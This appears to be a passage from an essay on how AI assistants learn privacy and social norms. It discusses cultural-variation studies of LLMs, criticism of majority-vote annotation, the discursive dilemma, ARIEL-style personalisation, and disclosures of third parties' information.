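Larger models still have trouble with differences between societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, each combining one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario.

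The models made societies look too similar. The spread of their estimates across societies was only 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between their estimates and the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a model with a correlation of r picks the stricter of two random societies with probability

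1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which comes to between 57% and 61%. Guessing would give 50%.

This is compatible with Strimling and others' earlier finding that models predict Americans' average ratings better than nearly any individual American does. A model can predict ratings well in every country by learning norms the countries share, such as that laughing is fine at parties and wrong at funerals, without learning how the countries differ.

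When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States ranked second. When the same answers were compared with what people had said in the survey, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies. So a city in another country that gives its assistant no local rules may get answers that reflect a model's imperfect estimate of American norms.

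About 70% of participants were students, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because the students' averages nearly matched the full sample's and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates. Asking in local languages helped modestly. The models' estimates were best for kissing and flirting and worst for ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about vulgarity. If so, models may also be weak on unwritten norms about who may pass on a neighbour's news, but the study did not test that.

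### The objection to averaging

Even a model that predicted a population's average opinion exactly might be a poor guide to conduct. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, make this objection to Delphi, the model trained to predict moral judgements. They recall a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close to the true weight. Averaging could work there because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. Talat and colleagues argue that moral questions have no such answer to check against, so an average of moral judgements mostly reflects what the majority already thinks.

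A model that learns the majority's views may learn its prejudices too. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. They also object that a trained model preserves the opinions of one moment. Slavery ended, and gay people gained acceptance, partly because some people argued against the prevailing view. Talat and colleagues call a model built from existing judgements "populism without democracy", because it follows the majority but gives nobody a way to argue back.

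The objection holds even if moral questions have right answers. Suppose three annotators judge such a question independently. If each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). But if a shared prejudice cuts each annotator's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time, and with 25 such annotators the figure falls to about 15%. Adding annotators therefore helps only on questions that most of them would get right.

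The people most at risk from a loss of privacy are often a minority. Most residents might not mind if a caller learned their address, but it could put someone hiding from a violent former partner in danger. She understands that danger better than the majority whose views outweigh hers.

Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, reply that describing opinions need not reinforce them. The World Values Survey has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them, and they ask readers to read Delphi's answers the same way. They add that no system can represent every viewpoint. Even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they used to test Delphi, excludes the views of people who support slavery. For an improved version, Delphi+, they had at least three people check each of about 78,000 questions from the public and kept the differing answers in the training data.

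The earlier objection that Delphi's outputs are verdicts, not reports of opinion, also applies to the comparison with a survey. The point about excluding views is correct, but it doesn't support majority voting. Someone who excludes the defenders of slavery can give a reason that others can dispute, whereas a majority vote excludes people only because there are fewer of them.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They write that a model trained only on a crowd's judgements will absorb the prejudices the crowd shares, and should be corrected with principles of justice. They also report that their crowd consisted mainly of educated white people in the United States. This correction would answer the complaint about prejudice, but the principles would need a justification that the data can't supply, as the previous section explained.

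### When majorities contradict themselves

Voting can also produce a set of judgements that no reasonable person would hold. Suppose the city is labelling examples to train its assistant, and in one example a nurse from a local charity asks for Dana's health-visit notes to plan a support visit. The city tells its three annotators to approve the disclosure only if the recipient has a proper role and the purpose fits the health visitor's reason for taking the notes.

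| Annotator | Proper role? | Purpose fits? | Share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Ines | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers break the rule even though every annotator follows it, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. A model trained on the bottom row would learn that the nurse has a proper role and that the purpose fits, but that the assistant should refuse to send her the notes. If she asked the model why it refused, its reasons would support sending them.

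It need not be rare. Suppose each annotator says "yes" to each question with probability 0.6, independently of the other answers. With three annotators, the contradiction arises only if one answers like Priya, one like Tom and one like Ines. The probability of that is

6 × (0.6 × 0.6) × (0.6 × 0.4) × (0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 12%.

Hiring more annotators makes these contradictions more common. In a very large group, about 60% would say the role is proper and 60% would say the purpose fits, but only 36% would say both, so the majority judgments would contradict each other in nearly every such case.

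The city could take the majority view on each of the two questions and apply its rule to the results. That gives consistent reasons, but the assistant would send notes that two of the three annotators wanted to withhold. The city could instead train the assistant only on the final verdicts, but then the assistant wouldn't learn the reasons. When a disclosure can't be undone, it seems better to withhold the notes for now and have an employee examine the example. The contradiction shows that the annotators disagree about both the nurse's role and the purpose, and the city can clarify its rules on each.

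A developer can also keep each annotator's verdict together with that person's reasons instead of holding separate votes on the parts. PrivacyAlign, whose annotators agreed only moderately about leaks, gives its judge their written explanations alongside their verdicts, though the judge still has to decide whose explanation to follow.

### Learning one person's preferences

If people differ so much, an assistant might do better to learn what its own user wants. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARIEL, a system that learns this from the user's earlier choices.

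First, a language model ranks the kinds of data, recipients, senders and conditions in those choices. It ranks data by how sensitive the user seems to find them, and recipients by how far the user seems to trust them. When a new request arrives, ARIEL looks for earlier requests that differ from it in no more than one respect. It then applies two rules:

- If the user approved the earlier request, and the new one ranks no higher in sensitivity or risk, approve it.
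- If the user refused the earlier request, and the new one ranks no lower, refuse it.

In the paper's example, a user once approved sharing their full Social Security number with a bank to open an account. The bank now asks for only part of the number for the same purpose, so the earlier approval covers it. If several earlier choices apply and conflict, ARIEL follows the majority. If they tie, or none applies, it asks the user.

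Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two existing surveys, one about smart-home assistants and one about student records. For each person, they used 60 answers as the history and tried to predict 10 others. The table shows the results for student records with GPT-5. The score combines the share of the system's approvals that were correct with the share of the person's approvals that the system found.

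| Method | Score for approvals | Requests decided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 relies on general norms | 62.9% | 3,020 |
| GPT-5 reads the person's earlier answers | 74.0% | 3,020 |
| ARIEL | 84.8% | 1,603 |

The earlier answers clearly helped, but ARIEL's further advantage came mostly from leaving the harder requests to the user. GPT-5 scored 82.0% on the same 1,603 requests that ARIEL decided, using just the earlier answers. ARIEL is therefore most useful for identifying when the user should decide, but it would have left about 47% of requests to the user here and about 24% in the smart-home survey.

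Earlier choices are also imperfect evidence of what someone wants. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) found that personalising a model's decisions raised its agreement with users by an average of only 2.6 or 4.0 percentage points, depending on the model. For some users agreement fell, in one case by 33 points. The researchers also showed people 611 decisions in which a model had disagreed with them. People sided with the model in 48.6% of these cases and against it in 42.1%. Those who sided with the model may have chosen carelessly at first, or the model may have persuaded them. People who had first refused access rejected the model's decision more often, in 64.1% of cases.

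### Keeping the spread of opinion

A developer can instead train a model to predict how opinion divides. It might predict that 70% of residents would let a contractor know about a tenant's asthma and 30% would object. The city would still need a rule for acting on that prediction, and following the majority would bring back the problems of averaging.

The earlier formula for impostors suggests a better rule. If the city does not know Dana's own view, the share of residents who object is a rough estimate of the chance that she would object. If an unwanted disclosure does nine times as much harm as a welcome one does good, the assistant should share the information only if fewer than 1 in 10 residents object (1/(1 + 9)), so 70% support is far too little. When there is time, the assistant should ask Dana.

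For now the city would have to get the percentages from people, because the models that Borah and colleagues tested were poor at predicting disagreement. This need not cost much, since Meisenbacher and colleagues paid £2,031 for 13,540 ratings, or about 15p each. The city would need to recruit people who resemble its residents, and include enough people at special risk for their answers to show up in the results.

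### Letting law or an accountable body decide

Some questions need one answer for everyone. The city can't let each officer, or each tenant, decide whether housing staff may search neighbours' complaints. A legislature, a regulator or a committee of the city council could decide instead, and the assistant would apply the decision even if it had learned a different norm from its training data.

Such a body can be as prejudiced as a crowd of annotators, and its members can fall into the same contradiction as Priya, Tom and Ines if they vote on each question separately. But it can notice the contradiction, debate it and publish reasons consistent with its decision. Residents know whom to complain to and can vote the councillors out. Talat and colleagues point out that no one person is accountable for the result when a model recombines the judgements of thousands of anonymous workers.

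One disadvantage is that a committee meets a few times a year, while the assistant may handle hundreds of requests a day. No committee will foresee the remark about Dana's bins, but it can decide that nobody may use signs of illness against a tenant in a dispute, and leave the model to recognise those signs. It should also review the cases that residents contest, so that its rule doesn't become as fixed as an old set of labels.

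### When the user and the data subject want different things

Personalisation works best when the information is about the user. Suppose Dana has let her assistant tell her cousin about her asthma, her depression and a recent operation, and it has learned that she is open about her health. The cousin then writes to ask how Maria is, and Dana's mailbox contains Maria's letter about her miscarriage. Dana's openness about her own health doesn't show whether Maria would want the cousin to know.

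ARIEL assumes that every request concerns the same data subject, so it does not rank or compare data subjects. If a developer used it here unchanged, Dana's approval for sharing news of her operation might also cover news of Maria's miscarriage. Adding the data subject to the comparison would prevent this, because the new request would then differ from the old one in two respects and the assistant would ask Dana. Maria cannot sensibly be ranked above or below Dana, so Dana's choices about herself should not decide requests about Maria.

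The wording of the question to Dana also matters. Asking her "Do you mind if I share this?" is a request for permission that isn't hers to give. She may know the answer to "Did Maria say you could tell people?", which the letter may leave out.

To ask that question, the assistant must first notice that the letter concerns someone else. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 97 invented situations involving data such as group photos, shared calendars and contact lists. Six models recognised more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to several people. But seven scored below 74% at identifying the other people affected, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing was appropriate. The correct answer on whether sharing was appropriate was always "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%, and the test can't show whether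 a model withholds too much. Identifying the people affected is a better measure, because a model can't get that right by always giving the same answer.

A simple rule would let users make the norms stricter for other people's information, but never looser. The assistant would tell the cousin about Maria only if both Dana and the terms on which Maria wrote allowed it. This works for the cousin, but it fails if Maria collapses in Dana's flat and a paramedic asks about her recent medical history, when Dana has always told the assistant to share nothing medical with strangers. The rule would follow Dana's stricter preference even though disclosure is in Maria's interest. The assistant should ask Dana at once, and its designers need to decide in advance what it does if she doesn't answer.

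The city's records assistant usually shouldn't learn privacy norms from the officer using it, because nearly everything an officer looks up is about somebody else. If it had learned from the Toronto employee, it would have had 160 precedents for the next look-up. The assistant can safely learn that an officer likes short summaries, but preferences about disclosure should come from the residents concerned. Dana, for example, might reasonably ask the city never to leave a message about her with anyone else at her address.
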